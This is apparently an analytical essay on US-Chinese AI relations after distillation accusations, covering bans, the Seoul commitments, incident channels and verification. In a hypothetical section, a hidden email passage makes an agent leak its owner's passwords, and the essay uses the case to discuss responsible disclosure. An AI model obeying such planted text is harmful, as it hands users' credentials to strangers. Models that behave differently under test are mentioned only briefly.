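In the June 2026 Global Times article by Chen and Zhang, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's institute, called the accusation against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic, meaning that Anthropic wants to stop others from advancing the way it did. The article also says Anthropic is using litigation to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against a Chinese developer. Tian also wants international rules that separate legitimate innovation from "malicious infringement", so he accepts that some copying could be wrong.

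### The strongest Chinese argument

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026) makes the fullest case that American companies and officials have presented distillation, a common technique, as a security threat in order to hold back competitors.

The argument starts from a point Anthropic also accepts, that distillation is a common and legitimate method. American academics have also trained their own models on output from OpenAI's models. The Fudan paper cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, and asks why the same practice becomes "theft" when Chinese companies do it.

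The paper's explanation is financial. It puts the cost of one training run for a leading American model at billions of dollars or more. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply, the original developer earns less on that investment and has a reason to ask the government for protection. Government help would be easier to justify for a security threat than for a breach of contract.

Anthropic could be exaggerating the danger to win limits on chip sales even if Alibaba did collect all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Those limits would also hurt Chinese developers that had never used Claude.

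Anthropic's own policy statements support part of the argument, because the company says openly that it wants to slow Chinese companies down. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026) describes a 5,500-word paper from May in which Anthropic urged Washington to keep China as far out of the AI race as possible. Anthropic warned that China could use AI for mass surveillance if it caught up. The two sides disagree about whether fear of the Chinese government's actions justifies slowing private companies as well.

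The argument's main weakness is that it barely covers how the accused companies got access. Anthropic complains of false accounts and stolen payment cards, and Alpaca's existence doesn't excuse either. The Stanford and Berkeley teams also published what they had done. And a warning can be sincere and correct even if it helps the company that gives it.

The Fudan paper also claims that American companies distil Chinese models, but its example is of a company building on published weights, which is not distillation and requires no fake accounts. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this after developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses, and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2.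 The case is a better example of an American company hiding its use of a Chinese model. It also shows that Cursor trusted Moonshot's engineers enough to base its main product on their work.

### What people and companies have done

Government statements are weak evidence of what companies think, because officials have their own reasons for sounding angry. Resignations, software bans and product decisions are stronger evidence, though each has several possible causes.

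The clearest personal case is Shunyu Yao, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on Claude, and resigned on 19 September 2025, 15 days after the company announced its ownership rule. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that he said called China an "adversarial nation". He did not name the announcement, but the timing fits the ownership rule.

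Yao said he could not explain the other 60 per cent because it mostly involved internal information. He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description of China, and he still recommended the company to physicists who want to start in AI. He moved to Google DeepMind, so China did not gain a researcher from his departure. Anthropic's language contributed to his resignation, but one case can't show how common such feelings are.

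In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" and said such fears can help a company justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it might. Since he also mentioned OpenAI, some of the distrust he noticed comes from competition in general rather than from concerns about China.

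Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has gone furthest by banning an American tool. In July 2026 it told employees to stop using Claude Code at work and use its own product, Qoder, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. Days earlier, developers discovered that Claude Code checked users' time zones and proxy settings and put subtle markers into the requests it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee called this "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation.

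Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk software and set its ban on staff use to start on 10 July. *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) cites an insider who said the company had found a possible "backdoor". A backdoor is usually a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system, whereas the reported code only sent information out. But a security team has good reason to distrust a program that secretly labels its users, especially one that can read the company's source code.

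Anthropic already barred Alibaba from using Claude, so Alibaba's order mostly required employees to follow Anthropic's rules. Alibaba may also have wanted more users for Qoder, or may have been retaliating for Anthropic's accusation, made public about two weeks earlier. The hidden markers probably also did some damage to trust, because Anthropic had disguised what its software was doing while accusing its opponents of disguising who they are. Its purpose was defensive, but it would have had a better answer to Alibaba if it had disclosed the check.

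Chinese developers have also made it easy for Claude's users to switch. According to the website China-US Focus, Moonshot AI offers an "Anthropic-compatible" API, so a programmer can run a tool designed for Claude on Kimi by changing one web address. This resembles the free help that Chinese companies offered OpenAI's users in 2024. It is evidence of a business opportunity more than of distrust, since companies everywhere try to make it easy for competitors' customers to switch.

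### ByteDance's decision not to distil

Chinese developers do not all treat distillation the same way. ByteDance reportedly began to restrict it in 2023, long before American officials threatened sanctions.

The most detailed account is by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, and Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises it in English. In early 2023 some ByteDance engineers used answers from OpenAI's API in research on a small model. In April the company introduced checks on use of the API and told its model team to keep GPT's answers out of training data. It later compared samples of its own models' output with GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labellers had secretly used GPT for their work.

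Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI laboratory, challenged the rule at least three times. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some of them wanted to add answers from leading American models to Seed's training data. Around the end of 2025, they argued that better data could make up for the lack of advanced Nvidia chips, which American export rules kept them from buying. After Kimi K3 was released, some proposed distilling only open-weight models, which would not require false accounts. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly refused this too. Seed is still allowed to distil ByteDance's own models.

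The second debate weakens Anthropic's claim that limiting chip sales would slow distillation. A chip shortage makes it harder to train on a rival's answers, but it also made more ByteDance researchers want to try.

Accounts differ on Zhang's motives. The Information reported that one reason was ByteDance's difficult history with the American government over its video app TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok carried "almost zero" weight and that Zhang wanted Seed to learn to build the best models itself. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* says the state-backed outlet The Paper quoted him asking staff for "long-termism and delayed gratification". All three accounts rely on anonymous sources. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) adds that the report TechNode saw did not describe a companywide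 ban on every form of distillation.

This decision has apparently hurt ByteDance. Several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic accused have overtaken its language models, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have named Tencent or Baidu, so Stan goes a little too far in calling ByteDance the one major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused. Not being named also doesn't prove that a company refrained from distillation, since Anthropic can name only those it catches.

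### Does naming companies reward restraint?

Naming the companies that distil could encourage others to refrain, but only if refraining leaves a company better off. Suppose distillation would bring a company a gain of G. An accusation costs it C, and the chance of an accusation is p if the company distils and q if it doesn't. Every Chinese company also bears a cost S from measures that apply to all of them, such as chip controls and the ownership rule. The results are:

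If it distils: G − p × C − S

If it refrains: −q × C − S

The cost S is the same in both cases, so it has no effect on the choice. The company does better by refraining only if:

(p − q) × C > G

To use invented figures, if distilling gained a company $100 million and raised its chance of being accused from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, an accusation would have to cost more than $125 million to deter it. The US government has apparently imposed no sanctions for distillation, and Moonshot AI released its most successful model five months after Anthropic first accused it, so the real cost may be lower.

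The formula also shows why careful attribution matters. If American developers often accused innocent companies, q would rise towards p, and a company would gain less by behaving well.

ByteDance currently gets little for its restraint on distillation. Anthropic still refuses it as a customer, and the chip controls apply to it as they do to DeepSeek. American developers could offer something in return, such as monitored access for the foreign subsidiaries of companies that let an independent auditor check their training data. ByteDance would be a difficult first case because, even if it has kept its own rule against distillation, it reportedly paid for engineers' Claude subscriptions despite Anthropic's ban.

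### American competitors share information

While trust between American and Chinese companies weakened, the American companies began to work together more closely. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies and Microsoft founded the Forum, a non-profit, in 2023 to advance safety research and good practice. The Fudan paper, which relays the report, notes that detecting distillation was not part of the Forum's publicly stated agenda.

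The companies have practical reasons to share information. Resellers spread their traffic across several developers' models, so one developer may recognise a network that another has missed. Competing banks exchange fraud warnings for the same reason. Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety problem in itself, because the student model may lack Claude's safeguards. If that is right, sharing information about it fits the Forum's original purpose.

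Bloomberg described the companies' concern as partly commercial, since imitations could undercut their prices and take their customers. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the Forum, a safety organisation, now also protects its founders' market. If the Forum asked that developer to report a dangerous fault in its model, the developer might wonder whether the founders would use the report to fix a shared problem, improve their detection systems or lobby for sanctions.

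This is an inference about how Chinese developers would react. The Fudan paper and the Global Times article mention the cooperation, but neither quotes a Chinese company that refused to deal with the Forum because of it. The Forum could reduce the risk by handling safety incidents and distillation separately, with different staff and a written promise not to pass information between the two.

### Was there much trust to lose?

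Some of the distrust predates these measures, since OpenAI and Chinese regulators were both keeping ChatGPT from the Chinese public about two years before the first accusations of distillation. Nobody appears to have measured how much the companies trusted one another before then, so nobody can say exactly how much the bars and accusations have reduced that trust.

Deception may also have damaged trust more than exclusion did. Openly refusing a customer breaks no promise, but a customer who opens thousands of accounts under false names gives the seller a reason to doubt everything else they say. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI passed customer conversations to Claude that included the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, many of whom had used routing services popular in America and Europe. If so, the three companies also betrayed their own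 customers.

The order of events partly supports this view. Microsoft noticed suspicious traffic in autumn 2024, almost a year before Anthropic announced its ownership rule, and Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for that rule. But OpenAI had begun to block Chinese API traffic in July 2024, a few months before Microsoft noticed the suspicious traffic. Each side can therefore make the other look responsible by choosing where to start the story. Chinese developers could also say that they used false accounts because American companies would not sell them real ones. That would help explain the false accounts without fully justifying them, and it would not explain why anyone would use stolen cards.

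Deception can't be the whole explanation, though. American companies have also copied one another, as Musk testified about xAI and OpenAI, but they haven't cut off all contact. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still share information, despite what the Fudan paper calls well-known tensions between the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies can sue each other, they answer to the same government, and none of them expects another to pass its secrets to a hostile army. The same copying by a Chinese company seems more threatening because American developers already doubt the intentions of the state behind it.

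The effect on safety work is the least documented. In September, experts whom Chen and Li cited in the Global Times warned that mistrust could damage safety testing of AI models and might already be doing so. Their example was a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release. British officials feared that American protectionism was the cause. Because the case didn't involve a Chinese company, it doesn't show that Chinese or American developers have withheld safety warnings from each other over the distillation dispute.

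## Which safety contacts can continue while access is barred?

Most kinds of safety contact remain possible because they do not require an account with the other company. The dispute over distillation is a bigger obstacle, since each company's lawyers may worry about how the other company or a government would use the information in a warning.

| Contact | Needs access to the other side's model? | What it reveals | Does a ban or legal dispute block it? |
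|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact points | No | Whom to call, and when | No |
| Incident warnings | No, though access helps in checking them | That something failed, and roughly how | A ban doesn't; a dispute may make lawyers cut the details |
| Exchange of test methods | No | Which dangers a company looks for, and how well | Mostly not, but export rules may cover tests for weapons or hacking skills |
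| Joint tests of open-weight models | Only to the published weights | The model's weaknesses and the testers' skill | A ban doesn't; sanctions could |
| Shared public commitments | No | Little that isn't already public | No |
| Outside testing of closed models | Yes | The model's abilities and weaknesses | Yes, unless the owner makes an exception |

American developers struggle to arrange outside testing even with each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Neither company bars the other over ownership, so lifting the ownership bar on Chinese companies would probably not be enough to let Alibaba's engineers test Claude.

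Open-weight models avoid the access problem. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The staff used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face needed no help or permission from Z.AI, so the two companies did not have to be in contact.

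Some test methods are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, may itself contain dangerous information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested exchanging methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a model and for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. He spoke at an October discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

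### A flaw in two models

Suppose a barred developer in Shanghai builds an AI agent that reads email. Its engineers discover that a short passage hidden in a message makes the agent send its owner's passwords to a stranger. They download one of OpenAI's open-weight models and find that the passage also works on it in about 30 per cent of attempts. OpenAI's closed models may have the same flaw, but the engineers are not allowed an account to test them.

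A useful report would contain the passage, the versions and settings of the two models, and how often the trick worked. It wouldn't need the developer's training data or any customer's email. OpenAI could then repeat the test. If the passage really works 30 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no success in 20 attempts is:

0.7^20 = 0.0008

OpenAI can therefore confirm the flaw without trusting the developer, but it would need some trust to believe that the developer had not kept a more effective version for itself.

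The quickest way to report a flaw to OpenAI is to tell someone on its security team. In the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), OpenAI promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The text makes no exception for outsiders in China.

The developer may also have to tell its own government. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also restrict sending undisclosed flaws abroad, except to the maker of the affected product. It is unclear whether a passage that fools a language model counts as such a flaw. If it does, the developer could tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's model but might not be allowed to warn Anthropic or an international forum. Some American security experts have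 worried that Chinese state hackers could use flaws reported under these rules before anyone fixes them, so OpenAI would want to hear no later than the ministry does.

Publishing the passage would make it available to every developer at once, but also to criminals. Computer security researchers usually tell the software's makers first, agree on a deadline for repairs, and publish afterwards. A deadline helps less with open-weight models, because users keep running old copies that the developer can't update.

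The developer's lawyers would worry most about admissions. If an engineer had tried the passage on ChatGPT through a reseller, the report could help OpenAI find the account and serve as evidence of a breach of contract. The lawyers would probably cut that test, although it is the one OpenAI would most want to see. They might also fear that American officials would use the report as proof that Chinese models are unsafe.

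OpenAI's lawyers would worry less about receiving the report than about answering it. American export rules can treat technical help to a foreign company as an export, and are stricter for companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. The rules generally don't cover published information. OpenAI could therefore thank the sender and publish a description of the repair, but it might avoid a private discussion of how its filters work. The lawyers would also ask whether the report was an attempt to learn what OpenAI's monitoring can detect.

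Competition law is a smaller problem here, since one company is warning another about a fault. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September that OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). He said OpenAI did not think they needed an antitrust exemption, and he compared the contact to aviation companies helping one another with safety. Lehane was not talking about Chinese companies.

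The companies could remove some of these fears with a short advance agreement that a report is not an admission, that the receiving company will use it only to repair flaws, and that the staff who read it will not work on distillation cases. Security teams already make similar promises to independent researchers. OpenAI couldn't promise that the US government wouldn't seek or use the report, so the developer writing it would still have a reason to leave out anything embarrassing.

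### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu, or Z.AI, as a signatory alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Each company promised to publish a framework describing how it measures severe risks and at what level it would consider them intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

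Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the time. MLex (2025) reported that more, including MiniMax, joined in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had also signed domestic commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do.

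The Chinese companies that signed have produced little so far. The frameworks were due in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework that December, none of them Chinese. METR listed Zhipu, MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI among the signatories without one. France's Mistral AI was on the same list, so nationality does not fully explain the missing frameworks.

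The commitments also create less contact than the shared signatures suggest. The companies agreed "to work toward information sharing" without specifying with whom. They also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Zhipu can keep that promise by sharing those details with the Chinese government, without ever speaking to Anthropic. Because the commitments are voluntary, Anthropic can do little about a signatory that breaks them except point out the breach.

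### Meetings in Shanghai and San Francisco

Researchers and officials met more directly around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-door discussions on safety as well as public panels. Major Chinese developers took part in workshops and international dialogues alongside universities, standards bodies and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds and tests models. The account does not name any American developer that negotiated with a Chinese one there.

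The most practical proposal came from a session on cooperation over very advanced AI. The two countries would need a shared way to describe and sort incidents, a standard reporting form and agreed thresholds for urgent cases, but not the same laws. They could also recognise each other's test results. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set signals and rules for the American and Soviet navies to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres, without requiring them to like each other or reveal how their ships worked.

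Graylin also found reasons for doubt. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as regulatory compliance, not as a research priority. Regulators cared mainly about controlling information, so he expected proposals on hackers and biological or chemical weapons to do better than proposals about AI escaping human control. Several people argued that American chip restrictions make models less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. That may be partly true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips. The Chinese participants he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

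Independent organisations can carry information between companies that don't talk to each other. In October 2026, staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia, and that Anthropic did not respond to questions about its contact with the group. The American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down the development of advanced AI if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia can describe Chinese companies' views but can't make promises for them.

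### The governments' dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. The meeting went ahead even though American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of distillation 12 days earlier.

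After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

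Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what a government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

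A channel is also useless if nobody answers. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Companies have no announced role in the dialogue or the channel, and Lim and Kok say private-sector involvement is missing. The American companies have shown interest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* that an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about the two countries working together and called communication between their governments a "starting place".

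The dialogue grew out of trade talks. Fudan University researchers consider the trade negotiators a relatively stable channel because they already meet often, but expect the discussion to lean towards trade. Negotiators could then use a safety warning as leverage. For example, China might delay technical talks to protest against a new limit on chips.

### Are exclusion and contact compatible?

One view is that when a developer such as OpenAI bars a customer, both sides lose the ordinary working relationships that make it easy to send a warning. The people who built those relationships may also move on to other jobs.

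Selling to a company doesn't always lead to a partnership, though. OpenAI sold to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and later reported Alibaba-affiliated users to the government. Other business ties have survived the dispute. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited beside Chinese companies at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November, and Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026). Microsoft may therefore be better placed than Anthropic to pass on a warning.

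The opposite view is that a clear bar makes contact safer. If everyone knows that Anthropic will not give a Chinese company access to Claude, Anthropic's engineers can discuss test methods with that company without wondering whether it is trying to get an account. The 1972 naval agreement followed the same principle by dealing only with avoiding accidents.

Unlike that agreement, which specified what the navies should tell each other, Anthropic's ownership rule specifies only whom the company won't serve. An engineer who wants to answer a question from Alibaba has to guess whether Anthropic would approve, and a cautious lawyer will usually say no. Helen Toner, who testified to the Senate on distillation, has warned against using intellectual property as a reason to withhold information about risks. A bar would do more to help contact if each developer published a short list of what its staff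 may share with anyone, such as incident reports and methods for detecting deception.

Some people would leave all safety contacts to governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued at the October discussion that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". A Chinese company that spoke to OpenAI without such approval could get into trouble at home. Governments can also send warnings without revealing which company had the problem.

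But an official channel can be slow. In the case of the hidden passage, the Shanghai developer would tell a Chinese ministry, the ministry would tell an American department, and the department would contact the right person at OpenAI. If each step took two days, OpenAI would hear about the flaw after six days. Officials might also decide that stolen passwords don't threaten national security and not pass on the report. An official channel therefore suits rare emergencies, such as an agent attacking another country's hospitals, while companies need their own contact points for ordinary flaws. Chan himself suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, which company engineers could do as easily as diplomats.

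### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The United States and China have reached an agreement during a dispute over stolen technology before. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and set up a hotline. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. It came only months after the United States revealed that personnel records on more than 20 million people had been stolen, a theft American officials blamed on China.

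In an early report, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks, starting the day after the announcement.

Measurements over a longer period were more encouraging. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted more than 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the understanding can't have caused the whole decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. Xi was then reorganising the military and fighting corruption within it, which probably reduced unauthorised hacking by officers. The United States had also charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was reportedly preparing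 sanctions in August 2015. Some of the remaining hackers may have become more skilled and avoided detection by FireEye.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the United States charged two men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, in a campaign that continued into 2018.

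The 2015 understanding nevertheless shows that the two governments can agree on one kind of bad behaviour while accusing each other of others. It is a less useful model for distillation because each government promised only to control its own agencies. The companies accused of distillation are private, so Beijing would have to police its most successful AI developers. The law on distillation is also unclear, while breaking into a company's network is plainly illegal.

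China is also under less pressure this time. The threat of sanctions was probably one reason it agreed in 2015, whereas Washington has apparently not carried out its threats over distillation.

### Could anyone check a new understanding?

The two governments could reach a narrow understanding that covers fraud but not distillation. Each would promise to act against companies that use stolen cards, stolen API keys or false identities to reach the other country's AI models. AsiaOne reported that, in Chengdu, Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Fraud is easier to prove, because a bank or the owner of a key can confirm that a card or key was stolen without seeing anyone's AI model. The Chinese authorities could then report how many of the referred cases they had investigated.

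Distillation would be much harder to measure than hacking. FireEye could watch for hackers in the networks of many victims, and other security companies could compare its results with their own. But only the American developers see the traffic to their models, and they have an interest in the result. Their counts of distillation could also fall because distillers had learned to hide.

Suppose distillers send 100 million requests to Claude in the three months before an agreement and the same number in the three months after it. If Anthropic detects 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, its count will halve from 60 million to 30 million, even though distillers sent just as many requests.

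An independent auditor could correct for this by secretly opening test accounts that behave like distillers. If the auditor opened 200 accounts after the agreement and Anthropic caught 60, its detection rate would be about 30 per cent. The estimated total is then:

30 million ÷ 0.30 = 100 million

With only 200 accounts, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 24 to 36 per cent, which puts the total between about 80 and 130 million. The estimate could reveal a fall of half or more, but not a fall of 10 per cent. It would be too low if real distillers hide better than the auditor does. It would also cover all distillers, so the auditor would need Anthropic's attribution evidence to say how much of the traffic came from China.

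China would probably want something in return for such an agreement. At the Shanghai conference, the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. He suggests removing a few less sensitive companies as a trial. Washington could relist them if the fraud continued.
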